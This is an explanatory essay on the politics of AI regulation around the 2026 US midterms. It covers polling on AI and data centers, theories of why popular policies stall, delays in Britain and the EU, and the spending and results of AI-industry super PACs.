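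But a member of Congress needs to address the reasons voters give, and she can do that without regulating frontier models. She can respond to anger about bills by making data centers pay for their own power lines, and to anger about land by supporting local vetoes. TrueDot also found that 28% of voters said the feeling that "politicians aren't listening" affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the facilities themselves. A public hearing might satisfy some of the voters who feel ignored.

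### Why voters need a difference between candidates

An issue can matter a great deal to a voter without affecting her choice. Its influence is roughly how much she cares about it multiplied by how far apart she thinks the candidates are on it. Suppose a voter rates the importance of AI at 9 out of 10 and grocery prices at 6. If she expects both candidates to handle AI equally well, AI contributes 9 × 0 = 0 to her decision. If she thinks one candidate is 3 points better on grocery prices, they contribute 6 × 3 = 18, so they decide her vote even though she cares more about AI.

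Candidates in both parties had reason to oppose local data centers. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,062 adults, found that 61% of registered voters said they disliked elected officials who supported building data centers in their area, while 8% said they liked them. Among Democratic voters, 75% disliked such officials. Among Republican voters, 44% disliked them and 14% liked them.

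Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It attributes this to candidates everywhere having turned against data centers, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. That is plausible, but campaigns may also have run those advertisements in races that were already difficult, or the message may not have worked. The comparison alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

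Some Democrats did draw a contrast with Republicans over data centers. Those who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned on tough positions on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown attacked his opponent over the issue, and voters who opposed having a data center in their community backed him, CBS News (2026) reports. In Hart Research's exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026).

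None of this shows that data centers changed many votes. CBS found that most opponents of local data centers also voted Democratic nationally, but that could happen without the issue changing anyone's vote. In its exit poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. If 100 voters from each party all voted for their own side, the opponents would include 87 Democrats and 62 Republicans, so 58% of the opponents would vote Democratic. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how the same people would have voted if data centers had not been an issue.

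The candidates' differences on frontier AI were harder to see. Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that in September, Trump was promoting rapid development while other Republicans took more nuanced positions, and Democrats called the issue urgent but had no common plan. A voter who wanted mandatory testing could not reliably tell from party labels which candidate would support it.

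Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Supporting guardrails could help a candidate whose opponent is against them, but not one whose opponent also supports them. The result doesn't show how many voters would give up a candidate they preferred on health care to get stricter guardrails.

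### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Voters who know little about two candidates' plans can rely on which party they usually trust on an issue. Political scientists call this habit issue ownership. In Pew's July survey, Republicans led by 14 points on crime, and Democrats led by 14 points on both health care and the environment. On AI policy, 23% of adults agreed with the Republicans, 22% with the Democrats and 51% with neither. On the other eleven issues, the share agreeing with neither party ranged from 21% to 33%.

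In a New York Times/Siena poll published on September 15, 42% of respondents trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. The difference was within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant" Democratic advantage in a survey of 1,074 likely voters conducted on September 16, 17 and 20.

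There are simpler explanations than a change in opinion during that week, though one is possible. The two-point lead was within the margin of error, so Democrats could already have been slightly ahead. The pollsters may also have worded their questions differently or reached different kinds of voters. In the Times/Siena poll, 82% picked a party, compared with 45% in Pew's, where people could say neither. Many people who pick a party when pressed probably don't have a firm view of its AI policy, so their answers may reflect which party they usually prefer. The Times/Siena results by age fit this explanation, with Democrats ahead by 32 points among voters under 30 and Republicans ahead by 15 among those aged 45 to 64.

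Democrats also led on AI in two later polls. Quinnipiac's poll, published on September 29, found that 42% of registered voters thought Democrats would do a better job on AI and 29% thought Republicans would. Another 13% volunteered that there was no difference, and 16% gave no opinion. Voters were less sure about the parties on AI than on the other six issues in the poll, where only 4% to 6% had no opinion.

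An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll (2026) asked roughly 1,270 adults in October which party they trusted to do a better job on AI. 26% said Democrats, 19% Republicans, 6% both equally and 49% neither. The Democrats' seven-point lead is larger than chance would usually produce in a sample of that size. But respondents chose "neither" more often for AI than for any of the other twelve issues, including corruption, where 41% did.

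Democrats went from one point behind Republicans on AI in Pew's July survey to seven points ahead in Ipsos's October survey, but they gained about as much on unrelated issues. Their position improved by eight points on the economy, seven on immigration, and nine on both crime and health care. Some of the shift could be because Pew asked which party people agreed with and Ipsos asked which they trusted. The rest probably reflects the Republicans' growing unpopularity before the election rather than anything specific to AI.

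## Why can a policy most people want fail to pass?

About two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, but very few choose a candidate because of it. Other popular measures that swayed few votes have also stalled, and political scientists disagree about why. Opponents may care more than supporters or have more money at stake, and legislators may misjudge what their voters want.

### When the minority cares more

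Imagine a district where 70,000 voters favor a bill that requires companies to test AI models before release, 20,000 oppose it and 10,000 have no opinion. Only 1% of the supporters would change their vote over the bill, compared with 5% of the opponents. If the district's representative votes for the bill, she gains 0.01 × 70,000 = 700 votes and loses 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000, so she votes no even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one.

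Suppose that 2% of the 70,000 supporters would change their vote over the policy. Voting yes would then gain the legislator 1,400 votes and lose her 1,000, so she votes yes, although nobody has changed sides on the policy. Winning over the 10,000 undecided voters instead wouldn't have been enough, because if only 1% of supporters would change their vote, 80,000 supporters would gain her only 800 votes. Campaigners who already have most of the public on their side may therefore gain more by making some supporters care enough to change their vote than by finding new supporters.

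Real legislators can only guess at these percentages. Hill argues in *Frustrated Majorities* that candidates sometimes side with an intense minority because they can be more certain of winning its votes. He thinks this may be a sign that representation is working. A rule that would cost a few people their livelihoods and only slightly reassure everyone else might deserve to lose, even if most people want it. That defense is less convincing when supporters are quiet because they haven't heard about a risk, since their silence is then poor evidence of how much they would mind it.

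### The 2013 vote on gun background checks

In December 2012, a gunman murdered 20 children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls afterward found that about 90% of Americans wanted to expand background checks on gun buyers. The following April, Senators Joe Manchin and Pat Toomey proposed requiring checks on private sales at gun shows and online. A majority of senators voted for their amendment, but it failed because it fell short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

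Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019), in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, tested whether the intensity of voters' preferences explains votes like this one. Senators serve six-year terms and a third of them face voters every two years, so the researchers could compare senators close to re-election with senators who had years left on the same vote. If senators fear single-issue voters, they should vote more as those voters want when an election approaches.

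Democratic senators were 7.0 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to vote with gun-rights supporters in the last two years of their terms than earlier, and about 10 points more likely in comparisons of the same senators over time. Republicans, who mostly agreed with gun-rights supporters already, did not change how they voted. Neither did Democrats who were retiring or held safe seats, which is hard to explain unless the other Democrats were worried about losing.

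*The U.S. Senate's failure to pass gun control legislation* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of the research, used votes from 1993 to 2010 to predict how senators would vote on the Manchin–Toomey amendment. Its predictions were right for 93 of 99 senators, leaving out the majority leader, Harry Reid, who voted no for procedural reasons. Guessing by party alone would have been right for 91, because only four Republicans and four Democrats other than Reid broke with their parties. The comparison of the same senators over time is better evidence.

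Three of those four Democrats held seats that were up for election the next year, as the theory would suggest. But the amendment would have failed even with their support, because all 55 members of the Democratic caucus and the four Republicans would have given it only 59 of the 60 votes it needed. It failed because of the 60-vote rule and nearly united Republican opposition, as well as some Democrats' worries about reelection.

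An intense minority can also help a regulation pass. Bouton and colleagues (2019) found that Republican senators became 1.7 to 2.2 points more likely to vote for environmental regulation as their elections approached. Environmental groups have many committed members, while voters who dislike environmental rules tend to oppose taxes and regulation in general and rarely choose a candidate on the environment alone. An approaching election made no difference to senators' votes on abortion, where both sides have committed single-issue voters.

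These minorities can be small. In Gallup's 2017 surveys, fewer than 2% of Americans named gun control as the country's most important problem, and fewer than 3% named the environment. The share who name AI is about as low, so low salience alone doesn't prevent AI from affecting senators' votes. Which side the few committed voters are on matters more.

AI seems closer to the environment than to guns, because few Americans want less regulation and companies, rather than a mass movement of voters, lead the opposition to binding rules. If the comparison holds, senators should become slightly more supportive of regulation as elections approach. But Bouton and colleagues chose issues on which interest groups spend relatively little. Spending on gun lobbying, for example, is about 2% of spending on finance or health lobbying. AI companies and their super PACs have much more to spend, so a senator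 may worry more about their money than about votes.

### Who pays and who is watching

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson offered an explanation of why a policy's opponents often care more than its supporters. He classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. When a few people would bear the costs and many would each benefit a little, the few have a stronger reason to organize.

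Suppose a testing rule would cost five AI companies $1 billion each and would be worth $40 to each of 250 million adults. The total benefit is $10 billion, twice the total cost. But a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars to stop the rule and still save money, while few people would take a day off work to gain $40.

Wilson thought such rules could still pass. He called their politics entrepreneurial because they need someone to act on behalf of people who aren't organized. For example, the lawyer Ralph Nader wrote a book about dangerous cars, and reporters learned that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him. The public became angry at the company, and Congress passed a car safety law in 1966.

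Wilson's categories fit AI imperfectly, because developers also gain from some rules. A company that dislikes licensing may still want one federal standard instead of many state laws. It can then publicly support "regulation" while opposing the parts that would cost it most.

Companies have more influence over policy when few people are paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. He found that managers usually got the rules they wanted when the public wasn't interested, because politicians relied on their expertise and let them help write the rules. Managers lost much of this advantage when voters started to care, because politicians then had to consider more than expert advice.

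The public now pays attention to AI, but not to much of the work on an AI bill. Few voters will know how a bill defines an advanced model, who may evaluate one or how many days an agency has to object to its release. A company that loses the public argument over whether to test models can still try to win on these details. For example, a short deadline for objections could make an agency's power to block a release almost useless.

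### Why a silent majority still counts

Many rules with thinly spread benefits pass, though almost none would if legislators responded only to voters who care now. R. Douglas Arnold explained in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators also worry about opinions that voters don't yet hold strongly but might before the next election, if a disaster happens or a challenger runs advertisements about an unpopular vote.

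In the invented district, suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI accident before the election, and that an accident would raise the share of the bill's supporters who base their vote on the bill from 1% to 6%. Voting yes would then gain her 4,200 votes if the accident happens and 700 if it doesn't. On average that is 0.1 × 4,200 + 0.9 × 700 = 1,050 votes, slightly more than the 1,000 she would lose by angering opponents. She therefore votes yes, even though her constituents are no more interested in AI today than before.

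Arnold's argument depends on whether voters can trace a bad result to something their own representative did, and a recorded vote makes this easy. In 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent. Not many voters had been demanding the bill, but few members would have wanted to explain a vote against it to a victim's family.

When a bill gets no floor vote, voters have much less to trace to individual members. AI bills stalled after clearing committee last summer, so most members had no vote on them to defend. Party leaders who keep a popular bill off the floor protect their members from the voters Arnold had in mind. A bill's supporters may therefore gain from forcing a recorded vote they expect to lose, because challengers can use it later.

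The threat of being voted out is also weaker when the harm comes years after a bill fails. If an AI system causes a disaster in 2029, voters may struggle to blame a representative for a bill that failed in 2026, especially if she can point to AI companies' voluntary commitments as evidence that the government was doing something.

### What legislators think their voters want

Unlike the legislator in our example so far, real politicians are often badly wrong about how many of their constituents support a bill. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) surveyed 1,803 candidates for state legislatures in October 2014, including 685 who already held office. They asked each candidate what percentage of people in their district would agree with various policies, and compared the guesses with a survey of 56,200 members of the public.

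The candidates guessed on average that 48% of their constituents supported background checks for all gun sales, when the actual figure was 84%. On the other six issues, including same-sex marriage and immigration, their average error ranged from 4 to 18 points. On all seven issues, candidates on average believed their districts were more conservative than they were. Republicans made larger errors, but Democrats made the same kind of error, and candidates in very competitive districts were no more accurate.

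Candidates in districts with more support for a policy gave higher estimates of that support, but their estimates were still too low. A legislator who makes this error responds to changes in opinion but may still vote against a majority she doesn't know exists.

Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians think the public is more conservative than it is because of who contacts them. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office. They note that the bias could shrink or reverse as different people become active, so legislators in 2026 may be making different mistakes. Interviews with 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland revealed a similar conservative bias.

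Congressional staff also misjudge public opinion. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed 101 senior aides in August 2016, mostly chiefs of staff and legislative directors. More than 80% said that constituents' opinions or messages were very important in their advice. Yet 91% underestimated support for background checks for gun sales in their own district or state, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Only 9.6% of the aides approached responded, but they were similar to other senior aides in most ways, although a larger share were Democrats.

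Some aides seemed to assume that constituents shared their views. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Alexander Furnas found the same tendency among government officials, lobbyists and journalists, according to *Elites Misperceive the Public*, a Niskanen Center podcast episode.

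Interest groups may add to aides' confusion about what constituents want. Aides who had more contact with business and conservative groups tended to be less accurate, although that doesn't prove the groups misled them. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues therefore ran an experiment, in which aides were more likely to treat a message as representative of their constituents when it came from businesses than when it came from ordinary people. They also estimated that about 45% of aides had changed their mind about legislation after a group gave money to their member. They used a list experiment so that aides didn't have to admit this directly. In a list experiment, people say only how many statements on a list apply to them. One group's list includes the sensitive statement and the other's does not, and the difference between their average answers gives the share to whom it applies. The 45% is a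 rough estimate because it is based on only 101 aides.

The politicians who put support for background checks at 48% may have had a better idea than pollsters of how much support would survive a campaign. When states held referendums on expanding checks, the measures did much worse than in the polls. Washington State voters passed one in 2014 with 59%, Nevada's passed in 2016 with just over 50%, and Maine's failed the same year with 48%. This can't excuse all the politicians' errors, since Broockman and Skovron asked them about agreement, not about the result of a referendum. But support for AI regulation could also shrink during a campaign, because the large majorities who favor safety standards have not yet seen months of advertisements about losing to China.

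Legislators may also misjudge how much an issue matters to voters. In an April 2026 Punchbowl News survey, senior congressional staff named the three issues they thought would be most important to Americans in the midterms. Only 6% chose AI or data centers (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff), while 93% chose the cost of living and 74% chose the economy.

Very few voters rank AI or data centers first, so the 94% of staff weren't necessarily wrong. They may have understood that ranking but missed that many more voters give the issue some weight. For an aide deciding what to put in front of a busy member, though, the ranking probably matters more.

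Better information about voters' views sometimes changes how legislators vote. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll of the district, had this effect. According to the Niskanen Center, Adam Thal found that politicians overestimated their constituents' financial struggles, but that correcting them did not change the politicians' opinions. These findings are compatible because a legislator who learns that her voters favor a bill has a reason to change her vote even if her own opinion stays the same. If legislators are underestimating support for an AI bill, polls of individual districts could therefore do more to help it pass than another national survey.

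### How often majorities get their way

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found that policy in American states matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. They estimated public support in each state for 39 policies, on subjects including abortion, health care, education and law enforcement. National polls include too few people from small states to measure opinion there directly, so Lax and Phillips combined the polls with census data on each state's population.

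States with more support for a policy were still much more likely to have it. Like the candidates' guesses, policy followed opinion closely but often didn't match what the majority wanted. Majorities got their way more often on more salient issues and in states with more professional legislatures. Salience seems to help because legislators risk more by ignoring people who are paying attention.

Individual legislators match majority opinion somewhat more often than state policy does. Matsusaka (2025) found that they voted with the majority 66% of the time, in line with other studies of recorded votes. The gap between votes and policy may arise partly because many popular proposals never reach a vote, although the studies also cover different issues. A legislator who voted at random would agree with the majority about half the time, so 66% is only modestly better than chance.

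People in competitive states and districts estimated that federal officials make the decision the majority would make only 35% of the time, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). The program's national surveys found 106 policies that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans supported. It had chosen questions that drew support from both parties in earlier surveys, so the count doesn't measure how often the parties agree overall. Still, Congress has many popular proposals to choose from, and AI regulation has to compete with the others for floor time.

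Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made the best-known argument that majorities don't matter in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used survey questions about 1,779 proposed policies between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one. For each policy, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, and recorded which side interest groups took. After accounting for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, they found that middle-income people's preferences had almost no independent effect on whether a policy was adopted. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

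Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same 1,779 policies in *When do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of rich and middle-income people agreed on 89.6% of them. That much agreement makes it very hard to tell which group the government is listening to, so they looked at the 185 policies on which the groups disagreed. The rich got their way on 98 and middle-income people on 87, or 53% to 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

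The rich did have some advantage when they wanted something new. The government adopted 37% of the policies that the rich favored and the middle opposed, compared with 26% of those that the middle favored and the rich opposed. Both figures are well below half, because in American politics it is easier to block a change than to make one. That helps people who prefer the status quo. On frontier AI, where federal law requires very little, that includes developers who don't want binding rules.

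Enns argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that middle-income and rich people can support policies at different rates and still prefer the same ones. Suppose 80% of the middle and 70% of the rich favor policy A, while 50% of the middle and 40% of the rich favor policy B. Both groups prefer A, so a government that listened only to the rich would still tend to do what the middle wanted most. Enns finds that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the rich.

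In a blog exchange, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), Enns argues that the evidence doesn't show that politicians completely ignore ordinary voters, and that more political engagement could give the public more influence. This matters for anyone deciding whether to campaign, because the public could do nothing to get AI regulated if politicians did completely ignore them. The blogger agrees with Enns that we can't learn anything about the very rich from these surveys. A household at the 90th income percentile might be a dentist's, and we can learn little from her opinion of AI licensing about the influence of a billionaire who owns part of an AI company.

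### Delay in Britain and the European Union

American parties and the Senate's 60-vote rule can't explain delays in Europe. In 2024 Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. It then won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, enough to pass almost any bill. But the government held back its AI bill. In February 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, because ministers now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright.

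Lundgren and Tallberg found a strong preference for safety rules in Britain, so public opinion wasn't the obstacle to the AI bill. The bill could also stall without a wide gap between British parties. Ministers seem to have worried more about investment and relations with Washington than about voters, few of whom were likely to leave Labour over the lack of an AI bill. Britain isn't a fully independent test, though, because ministers would have had less reason to wait if the United States had been regulating frontier AI.

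The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024 and then postponed part of it. The act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on August 2, 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved that date to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

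The European Commission, which proposed the delay, said companies needed more time because the technical standards they were supposed to follow weren't ready. European executives had also lobbied for a pause. Both fit Culpepper's account, since few voters follow the writing of technical standards and businesses do much of that work themselves. But even after the delay, the EU has regulated AI more than Congress has. The postponed duties mostly concern how organizations use AI, while the Act's separate rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

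Popular AI rules can stall without polarization, but polarization affects how hard the delay is to end. If British ministers change their minds, they can pass a bill with their own party's votes. In the United States, a party with a majority in Congress may still need votes from the other party to overcome a filibuster or a veto, and a partisan split over AI would make those votes harder to get.

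## Can industry money outweigh public opinion on AI?

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The elections were a good chance to see whether money can beat public opinion on AI, but the donors disagreed about which rules they wanted, and the two main groups they funded spent millions of dollars against each other.

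### Two networks with rival aims

Both groups are networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The larger one, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national standard instead of differing state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

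It is less clear how much the group has raised. By April it claimed more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Campaign filings as of July showed $75.8 million for its three super PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Some of the difference may be pledges or money held by an affiliated nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors.

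Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead its party arms. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Anthropic doesn't allow the group to spend its gift on elections, though a restricted gift can free up other money for campaigns. Critics questioned Anthropic's motives, saying the rules it favors would also help its business.

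The networks' aims differ less than one might expect from their advertising budgets. Both told CNBC they support some guardrails, and both want to protect children online. They disagree mainly about preemption. Leading the Future wants a national framework now. Public First has fought attempts to override state laws, but would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law.

Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. A federal AI law will need votes from both parties, so a group with allies in only one could block a bill but would struggle to pass one. By late October, pro-industry groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). The arms' separate names also make it harder for a Democratic voter to notice that an ad comes from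 a network that supports Republicans too.

### The model from crypto

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by cryptocurrency companies, and the two share a strategist. Fairshake gives fairly small sums to many candidates who are likely to win anyway, and spends heavily against a few opponents. In 2024 it helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and publicly took credit. Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency.

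Spending heavily against one legislator can influence many others. A group with $10 million could spend $100,000 against each of 100 legislators, but few of them would be in danger. If it spends the whole sum against one and that legislator loses, the other 99 may worry about being next. The threat works only if they believe that the spending caused the defeat and that the group would do it again.

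Backing likely winners gains a group allies and makes it look powerful. Fairshake said after the 2026 elections that its side had won 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, which is little better than chance.

Leading the Future's record also calls for caution. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. Its Republican arm spent $747,550 on Chris Gober, who won his Texas primary without a runoff, but Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded that races like his were never close.

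### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI safety, and was running for an open House seat in Manhattan. He was nowhere near the front of the field, according to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). An early ad warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" and crush innovation (WYSU, 2026).

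Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded New York legislators to weaken the law's reporting requirements and penalties, and Leading the Future supported the version they adopted. The group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stricter version, according to CNBC.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, while Public First supported him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all their primaries. Other groups that favor regulation also backed Bores, so the total spent for him was more than twice the total spent against him. He lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member.

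On one reading, the attack on Bores worked, since Leading the Future promised to stop him and he is not going to Congress. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, said supporters of regulation were trying to explain away an embarrassing defeat. He also said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that super PACs spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. The signal here was that anyone who pushes for AI rules without the industry's agreement can expect well-funded opposition.

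Bores told The Intercept that the attack spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supports regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attack and finished within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory".

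Calvin and Carson both had reason to present the defeat favorably, so comments from the other side are more convincing. Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result. Someone familiar with its strategy said the group was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that the group might have done better to support Bores, because Lasher wants a moratorium on data centers.

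The attack may not have decided the race. Lasher was the favorite, and a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had helped his side. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so although Bores lost, Manhattan still elected an advocate of AI safety rules. A legislator considering a similar bill could take some comfort from that, and from the money spent defending Bores. But she couldn't count on Public First to defend her too, and Kovacevich doubted there would be another battle like it.

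### What the money bought in November

The most widely quoted figure for midterm spending, $250 million, combines crypto and AI money. Crypto groups spent about $170 million of that. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures Sataua took from White's tracker.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto or AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a declared winner. The two industries had spent $74.7 million on those nine losses. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race, which Sherrod Brown won to return to the Senate, so most of the total had nothing to do with AI.

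Most of the AI money was spent before the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. The group chose not to spend much more in close races, although it had enough money to do so.

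The table shows AI money in eleven of the more competitive contests. The sums for South Carolina, Florida, Montana and Nebraska come from Sataua, and the rest come from White. Some of the money went into primaries.

| Race | Candidate the money helped | Who spent it | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future's Republican arm and Building the Future, a pro-data-center super PAC | $4.8 million | Lost |
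| Michigan Senate | Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | just over $1 million | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First | $960,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Maine Senate | Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | Lost |
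| North Carolina 1st District | Don Davis (D) | Guardrails Alliance, which supports regulation | $612,000 | Won |
| North Carolina 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First | $600,000 | Won |
| Montana 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $274,000 | Won |
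| Iowa Senate | Ashley Hinson (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Roger Marshall (R) | AI groups, including Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 | Lost |

Nine of the ten Republicans lost, and all three Democrats won. The Republican who won, Ricketts, was running against an independent. Knowing the candidates' parties was therefore enough to predict the winner of every race with a Democrat in it, regardless of who had spent money or why. In Florida, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

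Both networks defended their spending. *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, July 2026) quoted a Leading the Future spokesman who said its money would help build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard, spending on safe seats makes sense, since their holders may stay in Congress for decades. Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though some of its own candidates had also lost. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

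### Why the losses prove little

The AI industry's losses came mostly from backing Republicans in an election where Democrats did very well across the country. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 House seats. Wealthy donors with no particular interest in AI policy also lost. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) lists Elon Musk's candidate in Texas and two billionaires who ran for office themselves.

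The effect of donations is also hard to measure because donors choose which candidates to support. Money looks more effective than it is when it goes to likely winners, and less effective when it goes to a struggling ally who would probably have lost anyway. Rouhandeh thinks Graham received so much because the industry was desperate to keep its allies in an increasingly hostile climate. To find out whether the money helped or hurt her, researchers would have to compare her result with those of similar Republicans who received none.

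*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reported that the two networks' television and digital ads largely avoided AI. In most races, then, voters weren't asked to choose between the industry's view of AI and their own. South Carolina was different because the Democrat, Annie Andrews, used the money against her opponent, Graham, by calling her "Data Center Darline". About a third of voters nationally gave AI or data centers some weight, so the nickname may have lost Graham some votes, but a strong Democratic year could explain her 4.4-point loss without it.

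### Fear, access and lobbying

Money can influence Congress without changing who wins elections. A legislator may leave a clause out of a bill because she fears the industry will spend against her as it did against Bores. No vote or campaign filing would record that decision, so a lack of election defeats isn't evidence that the threat failed.

Donations can also give a company access to officials. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* describes an official who is considering an obscure bill while many strangers want to advise him. He calls back the group that gave to his last campaign and listens to it longest. The donations can be small. AI companies and executives gave $108,887 to Speaker Mike Johnson and $104,300 to the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*. Neither man was in danger of losing his seat, but party leaders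 decide which bills reach the floor.

Access to politicians doesn't guarantee their agreement. Senator Hickenlooper received $73,027 from AI companies and executives, and his office still pressed the candidates for Democratic leader to offer a plan on AI, though some of his donors may have wanted that.

Lobbying is cheaper than elections and goes on all year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it this year. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), though it lobbies on much besides AI. Companies keep their advantage in quiet politics even if they lose an election in South Carolina.

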